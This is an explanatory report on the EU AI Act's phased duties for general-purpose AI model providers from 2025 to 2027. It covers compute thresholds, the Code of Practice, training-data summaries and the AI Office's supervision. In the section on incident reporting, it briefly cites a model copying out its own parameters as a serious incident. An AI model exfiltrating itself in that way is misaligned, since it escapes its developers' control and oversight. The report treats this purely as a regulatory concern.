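# The EU's phased timeline for general-purpose AI models, 2025 to 2027: duties, enforcement and the attempts at delay

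## What the EU rules for general-purpose AI models are and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its provisions become binding on those they address only from a later day, called the date of application.

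Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to investigate and fine those companies since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### Models and systems

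The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it online. A second company uses that model to build a recruitment tool that reads CVs, scores them and gives an employer a ranked list. The language model falls under the rules for general-purpose AI models, which the first company has to follow. The recruitment tool is an AI system, and the second company is responsible for it.

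The AI Act regulates a system mostly according to its use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk for systems, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. Its examples of high-risk uses include CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the law sorts models by what they can do.

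The two sets of rules are connected because the maker of the recruitment tool cannot judge its own product without knowing the limits of the underlying model. The model's provider must therefore give documentation to the companies that build on it, which the Act calls downstream providers.

A general-purpose AI *system* is a product that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve many purposes. The usual example is a public chatbot. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it must follow the model rules for the model and the system rules for the chatbot, and the two sets of rules apply from different dates.

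### General-purpose AI model, provider, placing on the market

The legal definitions are in Article 3 of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the July 2026 changes marked. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before any release.

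"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. Under it, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

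The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and produces text is above the threshold, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, because transcription is a narrow task. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is broadly capable. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

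A provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges money and wherever it is based, so an American or Chinese company that offers its model in the EU is also a provider. Most companies that adapt someone else's model are not providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

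Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Almost any form of access counts, including a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model. The Commission considers that internal use can also count if a company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Because only the first release counts, each model has a single date of placing on the market, which determines the deadline that applies to it.

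### Models with systemic risk

General-purpose models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk" carry extra duties because lawmakers judged that their failure or misuse could do large-scale damage. The risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

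That standard changes over time, and a company cannot easily tell from it whether its model qualifies. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

For a common type of language model, the dense transformer, the guidelines give an approximation of the training computation C from two numbers, the parameters P and the training tokens D (tokens are the word fragments that the model reads). Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

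C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The factor of 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, counting the forward pass through the network and the backward pass used to correct it. The result is more than three and a half times the threshold, so the law presumes systemic risk. A provider can also estimate the compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent with either method.

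For models near the threshold, it matters which computation counts toward the total. If a company generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments that were useful only for what its staff learned, and the training of a larger parent model from which it distilled a smaller one. That last exclusion is generous, because a small model can gain much of the ability of a large one and still count as under the threshold.

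The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. A provider whose model is over 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not present systemic risk, for instance because its measured abilities are well behind those of the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating.

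The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for how advanced a model is. As computation gets cheaper, more models will pass it without being close to the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

### Who supervises whom

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Office is not a separate agency, and under Article 3 any reference to it is a reference to the Commission. National regulators cannot themselves fine a model's provider under these rules.

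For AI systems, by contrast, member states do most of the enforcement. Their market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, would deal with the recruitment tool and the employer that uses it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, oversees systems that EU institutions use.

There are two large exceptions, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a law amending the AI Act, redrew in July 2026. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. So if the company that trained the language model had also built the recruitment tool, it would answer to the AI Office for both, while an outside employer using the tool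 would still answer to a national authority. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas even when one company makes both the model and the system, including critical infrastructure, the courts and products such as medical devices.

Member states have been slow to set up their side of enforcement. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, which was due by 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites this figure from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank. The delay is a real weakness for systems such as the recruitment tool, but it matters much less for models, because the Commission can act against a model provider without a national authority.

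### The dates

The table below uses dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes of July 2026, and from two other sources. The date the amending law entered into force comes from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, comes from the Commission's FAQ. It still applies, although the official timeline lists only regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) under that date. "Yes" in the last column marks the rows that concern general-purpose models.

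| Date | What begins | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; almost nothing in it binds companies yet. | – |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, the first eight bans on AI practices and the provisions on staff knowledge of AI apply. | – |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers apply; EU supervisory bodies have to be in place and member states have to name their authorities. | Yes |
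| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force; it postpones the high-risk rules and leaves the dates for models alone. | – |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers apply. For systems, transparency rules begin, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban begins on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. Extra time ends for older generative systems to mark their output as AI-made. | – |
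| 2 August 2027 | Providers have to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox. | Yes |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems in listed uses apply, recruitment among them. | – |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products apply. | – |

By early December 2026, the provider of the language model has had to meet its duties for 16 months, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for four. The high-risk rules for the recruitment tool will not apply for another year.

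### Two common errors

The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026. Many people believe that all the duties began in August 2026, an easy mistake because 2 August 2026 is the Act's general date of application and much of the news coverage came then. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported two days beforehand that providers "will be required" to document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content, although those duties had already applied for a year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the change correctly in its headline. The Commission had explained in its guidelines of July 2025 that the year without enforcement did not put the duties themselves in question.

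Only legacy models, which are those a provider placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company released one model in the EU in March 2025, another in October 2025 and a third in September 2026, it has the extra time only for the first. The October 2025 model had to comply from the day of release, although the Commission could not act on a breach until 2 August 2026. The September 2026 model also had to comply from the day of release, and the Commission could fine the company for a breach from that day.

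Whether a model gets extra time does not depend on the company's age or size, or on when the model was trained. A model that was still in training on 2 August 2025 gets no extra time, and neither does one that was on sale in the United States by then but reached the EU only later.

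## What providers had to do from 2 August 2025, and what they did

Since 2 August 2025, companies have needed to have their documents ready on the day they release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU. Article 53 of the AI Act sets four duties for every provider, and Article 54 adds one for providers outside the EU. Articles 52 and 55 add the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

### Duties for every provider

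The provider has to write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and its evaluation results, and an annex to the Act lists the minimum contents. The provider does not have to publish it but must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

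Downstream providers, the companies that build on the model, get a separate set of documentation, for which another annex lists the minimum contents.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Rightsholders can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on a website, and the policy has to set out how the provider finds and respects such notices. The law firm Steptoe (2024) pointed out that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so a company that trained its model in a country with looser copyright rules still needs the policy if it offers the model in the EU.

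The only document that the Act requires every provider to publish is a summary of the training content. It is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The provider fills in a template from the AI Office, which according to Steptoe has three parts: general information about the provider, the model and the data; a list of data sources; and a description of how the provider processed the data, including what it did about copyright and illegal content. The list must name the main datasets and the top internet domains from which the provider collected text or images.

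The template is much less demanding about quantities. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that, for text, a provider picks one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it must post the summary on its official website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model.

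A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf.

Providers of open-source models do not need technical documentation, information for downstream developers or a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for the exemptions, a company must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, and not charge for it. Offering the same model under both a free and a paid licence counts as charging.

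### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have to notify the Commission then, which can be months before the model is finished.

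Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack or theft.

Article 55 does not specify how many evaluations are enough or what level of cybersecurity is adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail for companies that sign it. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk and decides whether a risk is acceptable, and gives it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it writes a Model Report on that model's risks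 and safeguards, which also goes to the AI Office. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Parts of the Code remained unclear to companies, including the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and turns it into a checklist. Companies have to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this analysis on 28 October 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began.

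### One model with its dates

Larkfield, a hypothetical company in Toronto, settles its training plan on 4 August 2025. It will train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold for systemic risk. It has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects to run them at 40 per cent of that speed. Training starts on 11 August, and the company releases the model in the EU on 20 October.

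Actual speed: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Time to reach the threshold: 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

Time to finish: (3 × 10^25) ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days

The training run passes the threshold around 25 August and ends around 23 September. Larkfield has to notify the Commission by 18 August, nine weeks before the release, because its two weeks run from 4 August, when it learned that the model would pass the threshold, rather than from 25 August.

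| Duty | Date for Larkfield | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | By 18 August 2025 | The Commission |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Before 20 October 2025 | The AI Office, which can contact the representative |
| Write technical documentation | By 20 October, with updates afterwards | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
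| Prepare information for downstream developers | By 20 October, with updates afterwards | Companies that build on the model |
| Adopt a copyright policy | By 20 October; in practice before collecting data | Nobody automatically |
| Publish the training summary | By 20 October | The public |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks | Before 20 October and for as long as the model is on offer | The AI Office, in a Model Report, if Larkfield follows the Code |
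| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Before and after 20 October | Nobody automatically |
| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay after each one | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Publishing the model's parameters under an open-source licence would not shorten this list, because the model is above the threshold.

### The supporting documents came late

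The Act required the Code of Practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies, researchers and civil society. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts three drafts before the Commission published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late. Companies then had 23 days to study it before the duties took effect.

The other documents came later still. The European Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is dated 24 July, nine days before providers had to start using the template. On 1 August, the day before the duties applied, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, endorsed the Code as a suitable way to show compliance.

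The late template was probably the biggest practical problem. Companies had known since 2024 that they would need documentation and a copyright policy, and could have started on both without the Code, but they could not fill in the compulsory template before it existed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two weeks after the template came out. A short delay with that first summary would be understandable, but much harder to excuse for a model released in November or December. Companies and governments that wanted to postpone the AI Act also cited the late Code.

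### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has the same legal duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in their own way. A signatory can still breach the Act, but the AI Office promised signatories some lenience in the first year.

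The Code has three chapters. Any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company can sign only some of the chapters, but it must then show in another way that it meets the duties in the others.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories to the Code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

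Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the Code in full, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta had still not signed, and neither had the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Code covered most of the leading American developers but hardly any of the companies that made the most capable models with freely downloadable parameters.

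### Training summaries: the first six months

Most of the public evidence on compliance concerns the training summary, because anyone can look for it. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the think tank Open Future checked three prominent releases from the first months: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 (November) and Mistral's 3-series models (early December).

All three companies had signed the Code, but none had filled in the template. Instead, each had published a short passage about training data in its ordinary model documentation. OpenAI's was a single sentence listing public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. It named no datasets or websites, so a newspaper publisher could not tell from it whether OpenAI had collected its articles.

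Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched more widely. The researchers, from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, technical reports and the legal pages of company websites by hand. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. By January 2026, with the help of an index of open-source models, they had found four summaries from other providers. They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but lacked the official title.

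The researchers graded the five documents by breaking the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the company had given a contact address. Each check earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and more important checks had more weight. They averaged the results into two scores, one for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and one for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it).

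| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The low grade for Phi-4 is fair as a judgement of the document. Microsoft answered the template's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. But Microsoft first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it is very likely a legacy model that needs no summary until August 2027.

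The grades also measure more than legal compliance, because the researchers treated optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that disclosed more. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it afterwards, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. Five documents are too few for conclusions about the industry. The strongest finding is that six of the best-known developers had apparently published nothing using the template five months after the duty began.

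Of the four providers that had published a proper summary, only Bria AI was on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, so signing was at that point a poor predictor of whether a company would publish one.

### Why the large companies held back

In January 2026, Euractiv, a news outlet on EU affairs, asked several companies about the missing summaries. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

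Open Future suggested that companies may have been waiting for a competitor to publish first, since nobody could punish them before August 2026. It also suggested that they may have been reluctant to confirm that they all train on much the same material, namely everything they can get from the public internet. Both explanations are guesses, but the first fits the timing well, because more large companies published as enforcement approached.

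*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026), by the same researchers as the January count, drew a harsher conclusion. It argued that well-funded companies could surely manage what small open-source teams had managed. That holds for effort, but it leaves out legal risk, which differs a great deal between companies. Bria AI's summary describes training only on licensed data, so the company had little to disclose and took little risk in disclosing it. A company that trained on much of the internet, and that copyright holders may sue, has much more reason to say as little as it can, although the Act makes no exception for such companies.

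### Training summaries: the months before enforcement

Maynard collected the published summaries in a public dataset and, in the summer of 2026, shortly before enforcement began, counted 11 models from seven providers. The providers now included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

Maynard thought most of the absent companies were relying on the August 2027 deadline. That cannot explain the missing summaries for Mistral's 3-series models and Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out after 2 August 2025 and so needed summaries on the day of release.

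On 7 August 2026, five days into enforcement, the Dublin team published a new count in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The team had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models still lacked one, excluding those with a 2027 deadline. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had now published summaries. Among Chinese companies, it found a summary only from MiniMax.

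The rise from 11 models to 39 summaries within weeks probably reflects both a real increase and better searching. There is no central register, and the team found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. OpenAI's summary was in a general help article about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Earlier counts, including the January one, may therefore have missed some documents. For example, Maynard's list does not include Bria AI, which had published months before.

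The number of missing summaries is less certain than the number found, because it depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary may be enough for both if Sol is a modest variation on Luna, but if Sol is a new model, OpenAI has failed to publish a required summary. The researchers treat their list as preliminary.

Some gaps from the first year have lasted. In early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, still listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, as models for which no summary could be found. The AI Office has since begun to look into missing and inadequate summaries.

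### What the summaries contained

The 38 summaries the team had graded by August 2026 mostly got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many companies wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, so without that detail nobody can check whether a particular page was in the training data. The template also has a field for the domains a company has crawled, but the team found no company that had listed specific websites. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Website owners need those names to block the crawlers.

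Other answers were too vague to test. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them for the model in question. Google published one document for a whole family of models, although it had trained them in different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often showed real differences.

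The summaries did contain some new information. OpenAI and Meta confirmed that they train on user data, which for OpenAI includes data from ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Swiss, Polish and Hugging Face teams said they do not. Maynard considers the disclosure about user data the most informative part of the template.

The size bands, by contrast, are of little use for comparing leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, are both in the top band for text. The Commission chose the bands, so completing the form better would not solve this.

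Nobody outside the companies can check whether the answers are true. The grades reflect how clear and complete a document is, so a company that filled in every field clearly but left out an embarrassing source would still score well.

### Documents that only the AI Office can see

The rest of the compliance record is almost entirely confidential. Providers give technical documentation to the authorities on request, and give customers the information meant for downstream developers. They notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. The quality of a company's training summary may not reflect the quality of its safety documentation.

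Several companies voluntarily publish safety frameworks, and researchers have assessed them, for instance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The published frameworks give outsiders an idea of what a company has committed to, but do not show whether the company followed them for a particular model. The public version also does not have to include everything that the AI Office receives.

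Incident reports are just as hard to count, since the Act does not require companies to publish them. One became known in the summer of 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of a hack involving Hugging Face. A lack of other public cases could mean that there were few serious incidents, or that companies reported them privately or not at all.

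Even the AI Office may have had incomplete information at the end of the first year, particularly about companies outside the Code. It could ask for technical documentation but could not fine companies that failed to supply it. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have classified their models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by then. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such providers and describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative.

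## How the AI Office supervised providers without enforcement powers

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, the AI Office supervised providers but could not fine them or force them to hand over documents. During that year, the only binding decision the Commission could make about an individual model was whether it counted as a model with systemic risk, and the Office depended on providers' cooperation for everything else.

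The European Commission (2025) described its approach in its July 2025 guidelines as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". It encouraged providers to work informally with the AI Office while training a model, so that problems would come up early and not delay the release. It also expected providers of models with systemic risk to report to the Office without waiting to be asked.

### What the Office promised and what it asked

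Signatories of the Code of Practice got the most generous treatment. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission said that until 2 August 2026 the AI Office would assume good faith from companies that had signed but not yet implemented every commitment, and would help them reach full compliance. It would not consider them to have broken the Code and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

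The Commission published this promise in three slightly different versions. In its answers on how to sign the Code, it wrote that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments, which left room to criticise a signatory that made no effort. This version also attributes the lenience to the Code's late publication and cites cybersecurity as something that takes time to put in place. In its answers on the guidelines, the Commission dropped the word "necessarily" but did not mention violations of the Act. A careful company would have relied on the narrowest version.

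Even the broadest version of the promise covered only commitments in the Code, whereas the public summary of training content follows a separate Commission template. Read literally, the promise did not protect a signatory that published no summary, although this was the most visible failure of the first year.

The Commission expected companies that did not sign the Code to explain more than signatories did. They were to report to the AI Office what they had done to comply and why it was enough. The Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. For example, a company that replaces the Code's Model Report with an internal review would have to show what the review covers.

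The Commission also warned non-signatories that they might get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office would know less about them. But the Commission could not make a formal request of anyone until August 2026.

Some providers were already training or planning a model when the duties began. The Commission asked any that feared they could not comply in time to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk, so that they could still launch on time. It also said it would take into account that there were still few outside evaluators of models and that their methods might be inconsistent.

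### Why lenience is different from a suspension

Providers' duties applied throughout this period. Only the European Parliament and the Council could have suspended them, by amending the Act, and providers would then not have had to comply until the suspension ended. The AI Office could promise only how it would itself react to a breach.

Under the Office's lenience, a company that released a model in November 2025 without giving its business customers the required documentation would have been in breach from the day of release. It would have faced no penalty from the Commission at that point, but it would still have owed its customers the documents. If the duties had been suspended, it would have done nothing wrong. If it had still not supplied the documents on 2 August 2026, the Commission could have started proceedings that day.

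The guidelines are less clear about breaches that ended before enforcement began. The Commission announced fines for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date" (2 August 2026), wording aimed at failures that lasted into the enforcement period. It is unclear whether a company could still be fined for publishing a training summary late, for example in May 2026 for a model released the previous autumn.

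Law firms described the arrangement to their clients differently. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* said that signatories had "in effect" a grace period. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* stressed that the Commission had refused to "stop the clock", and that providers should approach the Office if they wanted the collaborative treatment. Both are right if "grace period" refers to penalties and not to the duties. Mishcon de Reya also quoted the Commission as planning to enforce with fines from 2 August 2025. The Commission's text now gives 2026, the only year consistent with the Act.

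The AI Office gave up little by making this promise, because it could not have punished anyone that year anyway. The promise mainly helped signatories by making the Office less likely to hold early gaps against them once it had its enforcement powers. The Commission can also lower a company's fine because of commitments the company has carried out under the Code.

### A technical compliance dialogue, step by step

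The Office supervised providers mainly through technical compliance dialogues, which were informal exchanges about how a provider meets its duties. The Act does not mention these, though it does provide for "structured dialogues", which the Office can open before it requests access to a model or demands that a provider take measures. Structured dialogues are part of the Office's formal powers and became available only in August 2026.

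The provider usually makes the first contact. The Commission invited companies to get in touch "immediately and proactively" and, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, expects providers of new models to collaborate informally with the Office's technical staff. A company whose model has systemic risk has to make contact, because it must notify the Commission. The Office could also write first, but in the first year a company could ignore the letter without risking a fine.

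The provider then hands over documents through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential files. The Commission lists five kinds.

| Document | Who sends it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Every provider of such a model | The Act requires it |
| Report of a serious incident | Every provider of such a model | The Act requires it |
| Request to reassess a model's designation | A provider that wants the Commission to lift the designation | The Act allows it |
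| Safety and Security Framework, and Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter | They committed to it in the Code |
| Report on how the company intends to comply | Providers that have not signed the Code | The Commission asks for it in its guidelines |

A provider has to document and report serious incidents even if it is already in regular informal contact with the AI Office. In the Commission's view, these incidents include major cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or the model itself copying them out.

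After a company sends its documents, the Office's staff discuss them with the company. Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical company in Toronto, has notified the Commission of its model and signed the Code. Its new protections for the model's parameters will not be ready until January, three months after the release, so it tells the Office when they will be ready. Before the release, it sends the Office its Framework and Model Report.

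The staff see in the report that Larkfield used only English prompts to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and they ask why. Larkfield can run the tests in other languages and update the report, or argue that the results would be the same. If the staff accept the answer, they don't pursue it further, and the same people will probably talk again about Larkfield's next model.

Larkfield can also refuse to answer. In autumn 2025, the Office could only have asked again and recorded the refusal for later. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the model or put the same question in a formal request for information. An incomplete or misleading reply to that request can lead to a fine.

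In the European Commission's 2026 FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office explained how the dialogues would fit with its new powers. It called the dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clearing up questions. It wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because it would continue the dialogues and might intensify them. It would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

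A company that declined to discuss its safety testing in March 2026 lost some goodwill, but one that refuses now can expect a formal demand from the AI Office.

### What the year produced

The public record of the year contains few details. In the FAQ, the AI Office wrote that it had received information from providers and had held dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. It did not say how many notifications it had received, how many companies had taken part or what any of them had changed. In August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini gave a similar summary of the year, also without figures, writing that the Office had supported implementation, received information and conducted dialogues.

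One official was more candid in the spring. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex on 24 March, reported that the official wanted providers to do more to prepare. Some smaller companies had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information. Their hesitation extended to the training summary, which is consistent with the gaps that outside researchers had found in January.

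The best account from the providers' side comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and found the supervision "very cooperative". The companies Mätzler knows best had already appointed a representative, so they were probably among the more willing ones. The firm also has reason to be polite about the Office because it deals with it regularly. The account is good evidence of how the Office treated companies that came forward, but weak evidence of how it treated others.

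The two accounts are compatible, since the official was describing the companies and Mätzler was describing the Office. Together they suggest that the Office was willing to talk with developers, but the largest ones were slow to engage.

### The case for a cooperative first year

The European Commission defends phasing in rules generally by saying it can learn from the first ones before it applies the next. Its FAQ on the AI Act adds that this matters especially for a technology that changes so fast. The argument has some force for general-purpose models, because before 2025 nobody had written a Model Report under the Code and the AI Office had never judged one. The Office has to know what a good model evaluation looks like before it can fine a company for a poor one, and the Commission itself had acknowledged that evaluators did not yet agree on methods.

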